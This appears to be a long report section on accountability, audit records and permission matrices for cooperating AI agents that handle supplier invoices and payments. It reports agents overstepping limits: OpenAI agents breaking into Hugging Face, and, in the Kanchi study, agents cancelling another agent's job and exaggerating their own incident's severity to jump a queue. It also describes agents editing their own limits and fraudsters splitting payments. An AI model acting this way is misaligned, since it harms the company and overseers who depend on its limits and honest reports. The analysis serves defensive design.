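The question of who authorised the payment can have several correct answers. The finance manager gave Payments its permission months ago, a colleague may have started this payment run, and perhaps nobody approved this payment individually. If a log records only one of these facts, its reader can identify the wrong person. In Motion's example, a log of permissions alone would list Sarah even when a colleague had run the task.

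Responsibility is also harder to trace when an agent serves a whole team. If three people direct one agent in a shared channel, the last person to type may not be the one whose instruction led to the action. It is worse when several agents share a login, because an investigator who can't tell which agent made a payment also can't tell whose task it was doing.

The evidence available to an investigator depends on the policy for passing permissions. Under a ban, the list of grants shows which person gave each permission, but the agents' influence on one another appears only in their messages. A chain of signed tokens shows which agent passed on a permission, and a central server can identify the finance manager and every agent in between. Neither records a persuasive recommendation. If an AI manager approved the change, the record leads to a language model, so the investigator has to find out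 who appointed it and set its limits.

### Managers don't agree on who should answer

We can know who caused a payment and who authorised it without knowing who should answer for it. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter would hold the employee using the AI responsible for a serious mistake, about a quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% would blame the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

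These mistakes can spread quickly. Entrepreneur describes an employee of a large US retailer who used AI to automate customer emails. Because of an error in the instructions, the AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. The employee wrote the instructions, but somebody else presumably let the system email that many people without a check.

IT-Online's *AI is changing leadership faster than organisations are adapting* (2026) reports on a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders, 37% of whom considered ownership of AI-related leadership decisions inconsistent or unclear. Clear ownership or formal governance was much more common in organisations where AI was highly integrated (85%) than in those still exploring it (26%). Companies may work out who is responsible as they gain experience, or those with clear rules may adopt AI faster.

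### ALEX-3 and the missed errors

Giving software job titles may add to the confusion. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether managers check work differently when they believe an "AI employee" produced it. Wiles is at Boston University, and the co-authors work for Boston Consulting Group's research institute.

They first surveyed 1,261 managers in HR and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts.

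About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. Finance managers reviewed budgets, and HR managers reviewed job descriptions. Everyone in a field got the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the stated author. Managers in one group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Another group read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's chart. A third read that the author was Alex, a human who also reported to them.

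The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that really were errors, with recall, the share of all errors that the manager found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A manager can't get a high score by flagging everything, because that lowers precision, or by flagging only the most obvious error, because that lowers recall.

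Among the 813 managers who passed an attention check, the label had no statistically significant average effect on any main outcome. Wiles and colleagues then separated the managers by whether their own organisations already had AI agents on a chart:

| Outcome | No agents on chart: result with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label | Agents on chart: result with "AI tool" label | Change with "AI employee" label |
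|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.49 | +0.015 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Share of errors found | 42% | +1.5 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 45% | −3.1 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 62% | +0.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 12% | +1.7 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

Where agents were already on the chart, the AI-employee label lowered the F1 score by about 16%, raised requests for another review by 44%, and shifted blame from the manager to the AI. The human label produced no comparable fall in accuracy, so the effect doesn't seem to come simply from supervising an employee.

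In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass recounts an interview with a manager whose organisation had named its AI agent Kevin. When something went wrong, people asked why Kevin had made a mistake. Wiles makes a similar point in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. People blame themselves for an error in a spreadsheet, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might start to think the mistake was Steve's.

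BCG's Matthew Kropp, one of the co-authors, describes the extra requests for review as "passing the buck" in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. But the experiment rewarded managers for asking for another review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised them for asking if they had caught more. Most managers probably caught fewer than half, so asking was often the right choice. In organisations with agents on the org chart, the AI-employee label made these requests match managers' performance more closely. Some managers may have been avoiding work, but others may have recognised that they had missed a lot.

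### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The striking results come from the minority of participants who had agents on their charts. If they made up 23% of the final 813, there were about 190 of them, or a little over 60 for each label. The accuracy analysis included even fewer of them, because it covered only the 713 managers who submitted reviewed documents. With groups this small, a few unusually careless reviewers can change the result.

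A study with many outcomes and subgroups is also likely to produce some striking results by chance. If researchers ran 20 independent comparisons and no real effect existed, the probability that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The best protection is to name the important subgroups in advance. Bedard (2026) registered the trial in *AI Framing and Review Behavior* in January 2026, before it began, but the detailed analysis plan isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether the plan named this subgroup. The registration shows that the trial balanced random assignment by field, frequency of review and use of AI at work, but not by whether organisations listed agents on a chart.

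The researchers also couldn't randomly assign which organisations list agents on their charts. Organisations that do are larger, and their participating managers were less senior on average, so something else about these workplaces might make people respond to the label. Wiles and colleagues checked daily AI use, the technology industry and company size. None of these reproduced the pattern, which makes them less likely explanations.

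Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. Some managers may have checked ALEX-3 less because it seemed more established. But the human Alex had also been there for six months without a similar fall in accuracy, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

The rise in requests for review was statistically significant at the 1% level, the fall in accuracy at the 5% level, and the shift in blame only at the 10% level. A company that lists agents on its organization chart could reasonably test its own reviewers, but the experiment doesn't establish that a job title makes people careless everywhere.

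These figures come from a draft of 13 March 2026 that Wiles and colleagues marked as preliminary. HCAMag describes a July version, subtitled "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight", and also gives a fall of about 16%. A Japanese article, HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, describes a version with a different subtitle and a fall of 17%, and says the researchers named the behaviour the "hot potato effect". The figures differ little between versions, but some summaries omit a condition. BCG's *How AI “Employees” Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) says managers caught 18% fewer errors in an AI employee's work, without saying that this applied only to organisations with agents on their charts. Rogelberg's article in Fortune also omits this condition.

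If the finance manager receives a request that Intake wrote and Supplier Records endorsed, it seems to have the support of two named colleagues. She might check it even less carefully than a document from ALEX-3, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no handovers between agents.

### Why the AI employee can't answer

Blaming Supplier Records won't recover the $4,200, because software can't pay compensation. Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between the party people hold responsible and the party that can face consequences.

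Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, a computer program is, like other equipment, an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody expected. It can't be a principal or an agent. The rule that an agent answers for a subagent it appoints therefore doesn't apply when Payments hands work to Supplier Records, because neither is a legal person.

Whether the law treats an AI employee as an employee or as a tool can matter to someone who has lost money. An employer is generally liable for an employee's wrongful acts in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. When a tool causes the harm, the injured person may have to show that the company was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising it. So calling software an employee doesn't automatically give outsiders the protection they would have if a human employee had harmed them.

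In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case, the airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its website chatbot had told a customer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. It said that customers could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page on the website said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets and applied afterwards, and the airline refused.

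Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt, the customer, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

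The decision came from a small claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information and wasn't part of a chain of agents. But the reasoning would extend easily to an agent's colleagues. If Intake, relying on Payments, told the supplier that its money would arrive on Friday and it didn't, the supplier would have no reason to care which agent had made the mistake.

### Up the chain, to an owner or to the company

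A person or organisation has to answer for the work, and a company can assign that responsibility in several ways. One is to have it follow the delegation chain, so that each party that hands over work answers to the party above it for what happens below, much as a builder answers to a client for a subcontractor's faulty wiring. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation should transfer clear responsibility as well as authority, because otherwise responsibility spreads among so many parties that nobody can say who is at fault.

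They also call for "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where either somebody accepts liability for everything that follows or the work stops until a person gives fresh authority. These should be strictest for actions that are hard to undo, such as financial trades. A change of bank details would be a sensible place for one.

Passing liability up the chain works best between separate companies. If the finance manager's company hires an outside payment service and its agent sends money to the wrong account, the contract can make the service pay. Inside one company, Payments and Supplier Records can't compensate each other, so the liability moves up to the company that runs them both. Reid and colleagues make a related distinction between systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations govern under shared rules, and open networks with no central authority. Each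 step away from a single organisation puts more of the controls out of reach of the company that deployed the agent. On an open network, there may be no contract to pass liability through, and a company may not know who runs the other agent.

The second way is to give each agent a named human owner. Wiles recommends this, telling HCAMag that the owner should be held responsible if the agent does something wrong. In the draft, Wiles and colleagues add that companies should set minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and that asking for another review should supplement careful checking rather than replace it.

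British financial regulation already does something similar. Under the senior managers and certification regime, as Corporate Compliance Insights explains, the senior manager responsible for retail lending is accountable for the AI the firm uses there, even if nobody has updated the job description. Regulators can investigate and sanction managers who can't show that they took reasonable steps to oversee it, so managers have good reason to ask what the system does before something goes wrong.

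But even if every agent has an owner, no one may be responsible for the handovers between agents. Suppose the office manager owns Intake, the head of purchasing owns Supplier Records, and the finance manager owns Payments. After the fraud, each can truthfully say that their agent did its job. The company could solve this by making one person responsible for the whole process, from receiving an invoice to paying it. If that is too much for one person, the owner of the sending agent could answer for the accuracy of what it sends, and the owner of the receiving agent for what that agent then does. The head of purchasing would then have to explain why Supplier Records changed an account number based on an email.

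Ownership is also unfair if it comes without power. If the finance manager owns sixty agents, can't change their instructions and learns of problems only afterwards, naming her as owner gives the company someone to blame but prevents few problems. An owner should be able to suspend the agent, see its records and refuse responsibility for any use they haven't agreed to.

The third way is for the company that deploys the agents to answer for everything they do. This is by far the best arrangement for outsiders, because they don't have to trace the fault. The supplier can demand its $4,200 without learning which agent failed, and Moffatt didn't have to find out who had written the chatbot's answer. It also gives the company a reason to pay for safeguards. Inside the company, though, a loss that falls on the whole company may not lead any particular person to check more carefully.

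These arrangements are compatible because they cover different relationships. The company should answer to outsiders, its named owners should answer to the company, and contracts should decide what it can recover from vendors and business partners. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, similarly holds organisations accountable for their agents. It recommends dividing responsibilities within each organisation among the leaders who set goals, the teams that build and secure the agents, and the people who use them. It also recommends choosing points where a person must approve an action, and warns that people may trust a system too much because it has worked well before. The framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces no penalty for that alone.

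A pending American case may show how far the duty extends to the companies that develop the models. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state accuses the company of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result. If the court accepts that argument, California may not have to show exactly which agent did what. But OpenAI both made the agents and ran the evaluation, so the case may be less useful for deciding who answers when one company makes a model and another gives it access to a bank account.

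### What to record at each handover

However a company assigns responsibility, it needs evidence. A useful record of a handover identifies the two agents and the case they are working on. It shows exactly what passed between them, where the important information came from, which permission the receiver used and who granted it. It also has to name the person the agents are working for, the person who made the decision, and the owner who will answer for the result.

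In the example below, the company doesn't let Supplier Records change bank details without approval. The finance manager phones the supplier, learns that it never asked for the change, and refuses it. Payments then pays the invoice to the old account.

| | Handover 1 | Handover 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Invoice 318 | Invoice 318, following handover 1 |
| Sender and receiver | Intake to Supplier Records | Supplier Records to Payments |
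| Time | 9:50 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. |
| What passed | Information, a recommendation and a request | Information and a request |
| Permission passed on | None | None |
| Action requested | Replace the supplier's account number | Pay $4,200 to the account already on file |
| Source | Email from outside the company, copy attached | Original invoice and the decision in handover 1 |
| Sender's recommendation | Accept | None |
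| Receiver's permission | File a request to change bank details | Release payments of up to $5,000 |
| Who granted it | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Working for | Finance manager | Finance manager |
| Check | Finance manager phoned the number on file at 10:02; supplier denied the request | Software confirmed that the account number hadn't changed |
| Decision | Refused by finance manager at 10:04 | Allowed under the standing $5,000 limit |
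| Result | Old account number stays | $4,200 paid at 10:06, bank reference attached |
| Owner | Finance manager | Finance manager |

The case number connects the mail system, the supplier file and the bank. "Permission passed on" has its own row because a request and a grant can look alike in conversation. If Payments had given Supplier Records a narrower permission, this row would show its limits, expiry time and whether Supplier Records could pass it on again. The company should also store the version of each agent's model and instructions, so an investigator knows what was running that morning.

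The systems that carry the messages and perform the actions should fill in most of the record. Intake should write only its own recommendation. Neither the agents nor their owner should be able to edit the record later, because an owner who answers for a loss has a reason to change it in their own favor.

Keeping every detail of every handover would be expensive, and the records would contain bank details that a thief could use. For a question about an invoice's status, it may be enough to record the case number, the two agents and the time. A payment or a change of bank details should have a full record, with access limited to those who investigate or audit the process.

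A law faculty blog post from the University of Oxford (2026) argues that people remain responsible for a decision they delegate to a system, even if they document the delegation well. It says boards should see which decisions a system is actually shaping and whether that has changed since the last review. The finance manager could compare a month of Intake's recommendations with her own decisions to see whether Intake has gained real authority over them.

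## A permission matrix that covers passing permissions on

A permission matrix is a table that sets out in advance which agent may do what, to which resource and under which conditions. A handover record later shows which permission an agent used and who granted it. The matrix below, for Intake, Supplier Records and Payments, was created for this report and is not a published standard. A real company would choose its own limits and time periods.

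### Agents against actions

The simplest matrix is an action table, which lists agents against actions. Each cell contains one of six levels, and each level includes those before it:

- None: the agent has no access.
- Read: it can look at the information.
- Recommend: it can propose an action to whoever decides.
- Prepare: it can fill in the complete action, which a person or a separate service then carries out.
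- Execute with approval: it can carry out the action once a named person has approved it.
- Execute: it can act without asking.

| Resource or action | Intake | Supplier Records | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Read | None | None |
| Payment records | None | None | Read |
| Supplier's postal address | Recommend | Execute | Read |
| Supplier's bank details and phone number | Recommend | Prepare | Read |
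| Payments up to $5,000 | None | None | Execute |
| Payments over $5,000 | None | None | Execute with approval |

Published matrices for AI agents look much like this one. *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI*, a guide by PwC consultant Subbarayalu, sorts eight kinds of action into five levels. Agents may read, summarise and recommend at Level 1, and update records within set limits at Level 2. They may delegate at Level 3, where a person reviews the result immediately after the agent acts. At Level 4, a person must approve the action first, such as a payment or a message to outsiders. Level 5 covers deletion, which only people may do.

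Subbarayalu also says that an agent can't give a helper a higher level than its own. This ceiling doesn't fit the levels well, because a higher level means more human control. An agent with a Level 3 ceiling could let its helper update records without asking, but couldn't let it draft a payment for a person to approve. The guide also gives all delegation a single level, so letting Intake see one invoice's status would get the same review as letting Supplier Records pay a supplier, which is far riskier.

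Every's *Agent Decision Authority Matrix* (2026), written for a company that publishes articles and makes software, has four tiers: agents act alone, act and notify someone, wait for approval, or leave the matter to people. It appears on a personal GitHub page, so Every may not use it. Its handling of unanswered approval requests is worth copying. The matrix sets what happens for each action if nobody answers, and the agent never goes ahead. A person must approve any wider scope for one group of agents, but no row covers agents passing permissions to each other.

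### What the action table leaves out

The action table shows the finance manager that Supplier Records has no permission to pay, but not whether Payments may lend it that permission or whether Supplier Records may ask Payments to pay.

*EAIR* (2026), a study of risks between company agents, includes a test in which an employee assistant can look up only a public staff directory. The assistant has to ask for help from a specialist agent, which can read full personnel, finance or security records and replies in free text. An action table would correctly list the assistant as having access only to the directory, but private details could still reach the person using it through the specialist's replies.

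In the test, whether a disclosure is allowed therefore depends on who originally asked and whose record it is. In one version, the specialist can look up who the requester is and which fields they may see. This information comes from the signed-in session, so the assistant can't make it up. A matrix for agents needs the same information, so that Payments can tell whether a request began with the finance manager, another employee or an email from a stranger.

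### A pass-on entry for each permission

Organisations have long written such entries for people. The University of Pittsburgh publishes a table of its senior officers' authority, with a column for whether they may delegate it further, which varies by permission as well as by person. The chief financial officer can't pass on the general authority to do what they consider necessary for the university's business, but may delegate in writing the authority to make purchases of up to $5 million. Officers can delegate most other authority only to their direct reports, unless the Chancellor approves otherwise. They must file every delegation with the board's secretary and the chief legal officer.

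At the University of Minnesota, employees who delegate authority to a direct report must name the units it covers and a start date. They may also cap the amount, limit the authority to times when they are away, or forbid further delegation.

Like the copy flag, the pass-on table below for the three AI employees separates using a permission from passing it on, but it has more options than yes or no. "Narrower only" lets the holder itself pass on a smaller permission. "By request" means the holder must ask the authorization server. The maximum number of steps counts handovers, starting with the original holder's, so with a maximum of one, the receiver can use the permission but not pass it on.

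| Permission and holder | May the holder pass it on? | Who may receive it | Maximum steps | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice mailbox (Intake) | Never | Nobody | 0 | None |
| Read payment records (Payments) | Narrower only: status of one invoice | Intake, Supplier Records | 1 | 1 hour |
| Change postal addresses (Supplier Records) | By request | A substitute for Supplier Records | 1 | 1 day |
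| Prepare changes to bank details or phone numbers (Supplier Records) | Never | Nobody | 0 | None |
| Pay up to $5,000 (Payments) | By request: one payment | A second payment agent | 1 | 5 minutes |
| Pay over $5,000 (Payments) | Never | Nobody | 0 | None |

The action table shows which permissions each agent normally holds, and the receivers column shows which others it may hold temporarily. None of the three agents can receive permission to pay, so the payment entry in that column matters only if the company adds a second payment agent, perhaps for busy days.

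A company should also store a purpose with each permission it grants. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a design for controlling delegated work, records who may use a permission, for which purpose and operation, and how far they may pass it on. It also checks that nobody has revoked any earlier permission in the chain.

These limits belong in the matrix because agents can lose them when they restate a task. *MasDrift* (2026), which tests whether a user's limits survive handovers, warns that a later agent may learn what it has to do but not what the user ruled out. If the finance manager tells Intake to "sort out this invoice, but don't change the account", Supplier Records may be told only to sort out the invoice.

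### Who may send what to whom

A routing table sets which kinds of messages one agent may send another.

| Sender | To Intake | To Supplier Records | To Payments | To finance manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | None | Information, recommendations, requests to change supplier details | Requests for an invoice's status | Questions |
| Supplier Records | Information | None | Information, requests to pay an invoice to the account on file | Requests for approval |
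| Payments | Invoice status | Questions about a supplier | None | Requests for approval |

No agent may ask Payments to use an account other than the one on file. If Intake sends Payments a new account number and calls it urgent, the message system rejects the request before the model behind Payments reads it.

Some companies will also need a table of which agents may start which others. *Agent Permission Tiers*, a document from an open-source software project, lets agents that review code or write documentation start only helpers that explore files. They can't start one that writes code, because that would turn permission to analyse into permission to change things. For the same reason, Intake shouldn't be able to start a helper that pays invoices.

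### Forbidden combinations

Narrow permissions can be dangerous together, so the matrix also needs rules about combinations. Three would cover the main risks in this example:

- An agent that has prepared a change to a supplier's bank details may not pay that supplier for 30 days, even with a borrowed permission.
- No payment may go to a changed account until the phone system has recorded a call to the supplier and the finance manager has approved the change.
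- Nobody may use a phone number for that call if it has changed in the past 30 days.

The system applies these rules to the supplier's whole history, across agents and sessions. The 30 days are a compromise. A patient fraudster could wait longer, and an honest supplier that changes its phone number and bank together would need another form of confirmation.

### Limits on totals

Payments can release up to $5,000 without approval, but the action table doesn't limit how often. Suppose a fraudster wants $24,000. One invoice for that amount would need the finance manager's approval, but five smaller ones would not:

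5 × $4,800 = $24,000

If Payments released 40 such payments in a day, the company would lose $192,000 even though each payment was under the $5,000 limit. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, notes that valid payments can exceed what the user intended through repetition, splitting or timing. Agents working together can also divide the payments among themselves.

The matrix therefore sets three limits that apply to all agents together:

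- They may pay at most $15,000 without approval in any 24 hours.
- They may pay at most $5,000 to one supplier without approval in any seven days.
- They may make at most one payment in any 24 hours to accounts that changed in the past 30 days.

If all five $4,800 invoices name the same supplier, the second brings the week's total to $9,600 and needs approval. If they name five suppliers, the first three total $14,400, and the fourth would push the total over $15,000. The fraudster could still take $14,400 that day, so the limits reduce the loss without preventing it. They also mean that an honest supplier that sends two $3,000 invoices in a week will have to wait for the manager's approval.

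The wording of the $15,000 limit matters. If it applied to each calendar day, agents could pay $15,000 just before midnight and another $15,000 just after. If each of three payment agents had its own limit, they could pay $45,000 together.

The third limit counts payments because a dollar limit works less well there. *ActWithin* (2026) compares the two for batches in which an agent may replace some of the intended payees. Suppose a batch has one invoice for $4,200 and nine for $400, and the company wants to allow one replacement. A dollar limit has to be at least $4,200 to cover the largest invoice. But then an agent could redirect all nine small payments, worth $3,600 in total, and leave nine suppliers unpaid. A limit of one replacement prevents that. A correctly set manual count gives the same protection as the system *ActWithin* proposes, so a company may not need special software.

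*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes tokens for agents in which each budget is a limit for that token, not a running balance, so another system has to track the total.

Two other designs keep a running balance as agents hand over work. Under *Concordat* (2026), a software framework, the sender's budget falls by the amount it gives the receiver. If Payments has $10,000 left and gives a second payment agent $4,200, it keeps $5,800, and the two together still have $10,000. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a sender with $5,000 could "give" −$1,000 and end up with $6,000. The developers fixed this in the next version, but the mistake shows why a company should test its limits with invalid amounts as well as ordinary ones. *AESP* (2026) instead sets aside the helper's limit from the parent's remaining budget and also deducts each of the helper's payments from the parent's budget. It sends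 every request for review to a person, so a parent agent can't approve its own helper's spending.

Even a correct balance may not keep agents within a shared limit if two of them read it at once. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. Two requests for $4,000 arrive together when $5,000 is left for the month. If both checks read the balance before either payment goes out, both succeed, and the agent exceeds its monthly limit by $3,000. The paper's system handles one request at a time and reserves the money before it authorises the payment, so only $1,000 is left for the second request, which fails. The case is invented and the paper describes its authors' own product, but reserving first is a sound rule for any shared total.

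### The invoice, row by row

Suppose the agents have already paid $6,000 to other suppliers in the past 24 hours, and nothing to this one in the past week. The $4,200 invoice arrives with the forged request to change bank details:

| Step | Entry that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intake opens the email | Action table: Intake may read the mailbox | Allowed |
| Intake sends Supplier Records the new account number and recommends the change | Routing table: Intake may send this request | Allowed |
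| Supplier Records fills in the change | Action table: Supplier Records may prepare it | The file stays the same, and Payments holds the invoice |
| Supplier Records asks for approval | Routing table: it may ask the finance manager | Allowed |
| Finance manager phones the supplier | Combinations: the phone number hasn't changed in 30 days | Supplier denies the request, and the manager refuses it |
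| Supplier Records asks Payments to pay | Routing table: only to the account on file | Allowed |
| Payments prepares to release $4,200 | Action table: up to $5,000 without approval | Allowed |
| System checks the totals | $10,200 of $15,000 for the day, $4,200 of $5,000 for this supplier | Allowed, and the system reserves $4,200 |
| Payments releases the money | No permission passes between agents | $4,200 goes to the old account |

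If Supplier Records asked for permission to make the payment itself, the server would refuse because the agent isn't on the list of receivers. Even if someone had added it by mistake, the rule on combinations would block the payment.

If the supplier had confirmed the change, the approval would have had to cover the exact account number. Blackburn and colleagues tie each approval to a hash of the whole transaction, including the destination account. If someone swaps the account after the manager approves, the hash no longer matches and the approval is void. Their system doesn't protect against an authorised person who believes a false invoice, and neither does this matrix. If the fraudster had an accomplice answering the supplier's phone, the manager could approve the change and lose the money.

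### What each position would change

This matrix mixes the positions, with different pass-on rules for different permissions. Someone who held one position consistently would change these entries:

| Entry | Only people grant permissions | Agents pass on narrower permissions | A server decides each handover | AI managers assign permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See one invoice's status | Never | Narrower only | By request | AI manager may grant it |
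| Pay up to $5,000 | Never | Narrower only | By request | AI manager may assign it to agents the finance manager has named |
| Prepare bank changes | Never | Narrower only | By request | AI manager may assign it within limits people set |
| Approve a payment over $5,000 | Finance manager | Finance manager | Finance manager | AI manager up to a set amount, then finance manager |
| Maximum steps | 0 | Set for each permission | 1, then a new request | Set by people |

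The strictest position makes the pass-on table unnecessary, since every entry would be "never", but it still requires the routing table to control requests. A supporter of narrowing would keep the pass-on table and would also need a shared record of totals and combinations.

If the server decided every handover, an outage would block even Intake's hour of access. A supporter of AI managers would add a column to the action table and another to the routing table. The new agent would need limits on its power to assign permissions, including a ban on assigning any to itself.

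### Where the rules take effect

The company has to enforce each table in the matrix through a system that can refuse an action, because a spreadsheet can't. The bank connection should reject unapproved payments over $5,000, and the supplier file should reject unconfirmed changes. The message system can enforce the routing table, while the authorization server handles requests to pass on permissions. One shared record has to track totals and combinations, because no agent sees all the others' payments. Services should also refuse narrowed tokens that the pass-on table doesn't allow.

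Copying the tables into an agent's instructions may help it avoid pointless requests, but it isn't a substitute for enforcing them. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, gave pairs of agents separate jobs on a shared system. Each agent's written assignment covered only its own job, but its permissions let it cancel the other agent's job. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed, whether a menu listed actions against the other agent's work, and whether the menu stated the benefit of those actions.

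When all three were present, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in 52 of 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. When the menu didn't list those actions, none of the three models interfered, even though they still had the tool to do so. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, didn't interfere in any of 100 similar runs. A company could reduce the risk by choosing its model and menus carefully, but it would have to test again whenever either changed.

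A check outside the agents was more dependable. In a second setting, where agents handled security incidents, it blocked every attempt to act on the other agent's incident. The other agent missed a deadline it could have met in at most 1 run, down from 15 in 40. But the check still allowed an agent to exaggerate the severity of its own incident and take the other's place in the queue, because the agent was changing only its own record.

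The invoice matrix has a similar weakness. Supplier Records is allowed to change postal addresses without asking, so it might label a new account number an "address correction" and change that without asking too. Software should choose the row based on which field changes, not on the agent's description. It should also get amounts, dates and phone records from the systems that hold them.

### Who may edit the matrix

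If Payments could edit its own row, it could raise its limit from $5,000 to $50,000 and then make a payment that passed every check. The fraudster would only have to persuade it to raise the limit before paying. Banning agents from editing their own rows isn't enough, since two agents could raise each other's limits. Agents should have no right to edit any part of the matrix, though they may recommend changes.

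The same applies to anything that determines how the matrix works, including the lists of receivers, the records of past payments, the code that matches tools to actions and the menus that agents see. Kanchi warns that an insider could provoke interference by changing only what a menu lists, and that the logs would attribute the interference to the agent.

The people who edit the matrix also need limits. The finance manager should be able to lower a limit or suspend an agent at once, because a mistaken reduction causes only delay. She should need a second person's approval to raise a limit or add a receiver, so that a fraudster who fools or impersonates her can't gain access to the whole system. Muruaga includes signed policy files among the parts an attacker must not be able to alter. A gateway could reject a new matrix unless both people had signed it.

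An AI manager can still have some discretion. People could allow it to grant access to an invoice's status for up to an hour. It could then choose to grant only ten minutes, but it couldn't raise the one-hour limit or add a new receiver.

### When the company decides differently

Even a perfectly enforced matrix may not reflect how authority works in the company. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) argues that authority has to match across people's actual roles and influence, business vocabulary, written procedures, computer permissions and the outside world. An agent configured from only one of these may miss conflicts with the others.

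Shariff describes an invented company where a regional director must approve discounts above 10%. A new director now has that authority, but sales staff still ask the previous one, whom they trust. The computer system also still lists the previous director, so it would block the new one. The sales department measures discounts from the list price, while finance measures them from the price after standard terms. If the list price is $100, standard terms reduce it to $95 and the customer pays $88, sales calculates a 12% discount and finance about 7%. The director needs to approve the discount only if it is measured the sales department's way.

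To measure gaps between written and actual authority, Shariff would compare recorded approvers with the people who really decided, study who communicates with whom, and ask staff whom they consult. Shariff would combine the results into a score called the "DNA-Coefficient", where zero means that the two match. A separate label shows the direction of any difference. The score would count only after people from the business, technical and compliance sides had each confirmed it, which would prevent the technology department from declaring its own settings correct.

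Nobody has tested the score, and Shariff gives no weights for combining the three measurements. Studying employees' communications would also raise privacy problems. But comparing decisions is useful even without a score. For example, if the finance manager approved 50 changes of bank details last year, and emails show that a purchasing clerk had already decided 20 of them, then the clerk held the real authority in 40% of cases.

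That figure doesn't show whether the company should change the matrix or the practice. If the clerk knows the suppliers and always phones them, the company could make the clerk the approver. If the clerk decides from emails alone, the company should enforce its existing rule, because changing the matrix to match the habit would make a weak check official policy.

Practice can also change without anyone noticing. Subbarayalu imagines a team that approves 40 messages a day from an agent and spends an average of four minutes on each. Six months later it spends 22 seconds. The matrix entry is still "execute with approval", but the agent is getting close to the "execute" level. Tracking review times and the share of refusals would reveal this sooner than counting approvals.

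Shariff also asks who controls an agent's goals, its permission limits and the records it consults about its own authority. Shariff recommends that an independent group, such as an internal audit team or a board committee, oversee whoever has that control. For the invoice process, an auditor could check each quarter who edited the matrix and whether those people benefited from the edits.

### When the table grows too large

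Three agents and six actions make 18 cells in the action table, which one person can check. With 60 agents and 100 actions there are 6,000. The routing table has a cell for each ordered pair of agents:

60 × 59 = 3,540

Identifying forbidden combinations also means considering 4,950 possible pairs of actions, and adding separate rows for individual invoices would make the matrix too large to maintain.

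The company can shrink the tables by assigning permissions to roles. If the 60 agents fill eight roles, the action table needs 800 cells and the routing table 64, including messages between agents in the same role. Empty cells can mean "none" in the action and routing tables and "never" in the pass-on table, so people only have to fill in the other cells. But someone may widen a whole role's permissions because one agent needs more access. Giving that agent an exception with an expiry date would be safer.

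Kanchi considers it impractical to rewrite access rules for each task, because companies change permissions slowly while assignments can change every hour. But the rules can stay the same while the company's workflow system records who is working on what. For example, Payments' role might allow it to pay any supplier up to $5,000, and the bank connection could also check that invoice 318 is assigned to Payments and names the supplier being paid, so nobody would have to add a row to the matrix for that invoice.

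Ibrahim and Li also consider it infeasible to list everything an agent might do. They would instead limit which resources it can reach and reuse the company's existing permissions, for example by letting an employee's assistant read only documents that the employee can read. This saves work but copies old mistakes. If everyone in finance can open a folder of suppliers' bank details because nobody restricted it, their agents could open it too, and would probably read more of it than the employees do.

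The company can reserve the most careful entries for actions that move money, change who receives it or give an agent more access. For harmless actions, such as checking whether an invoice has gone out, one rule for a group of agents is enough. Every exception should have an owner and a review date, and should lapse if nobody renews it.
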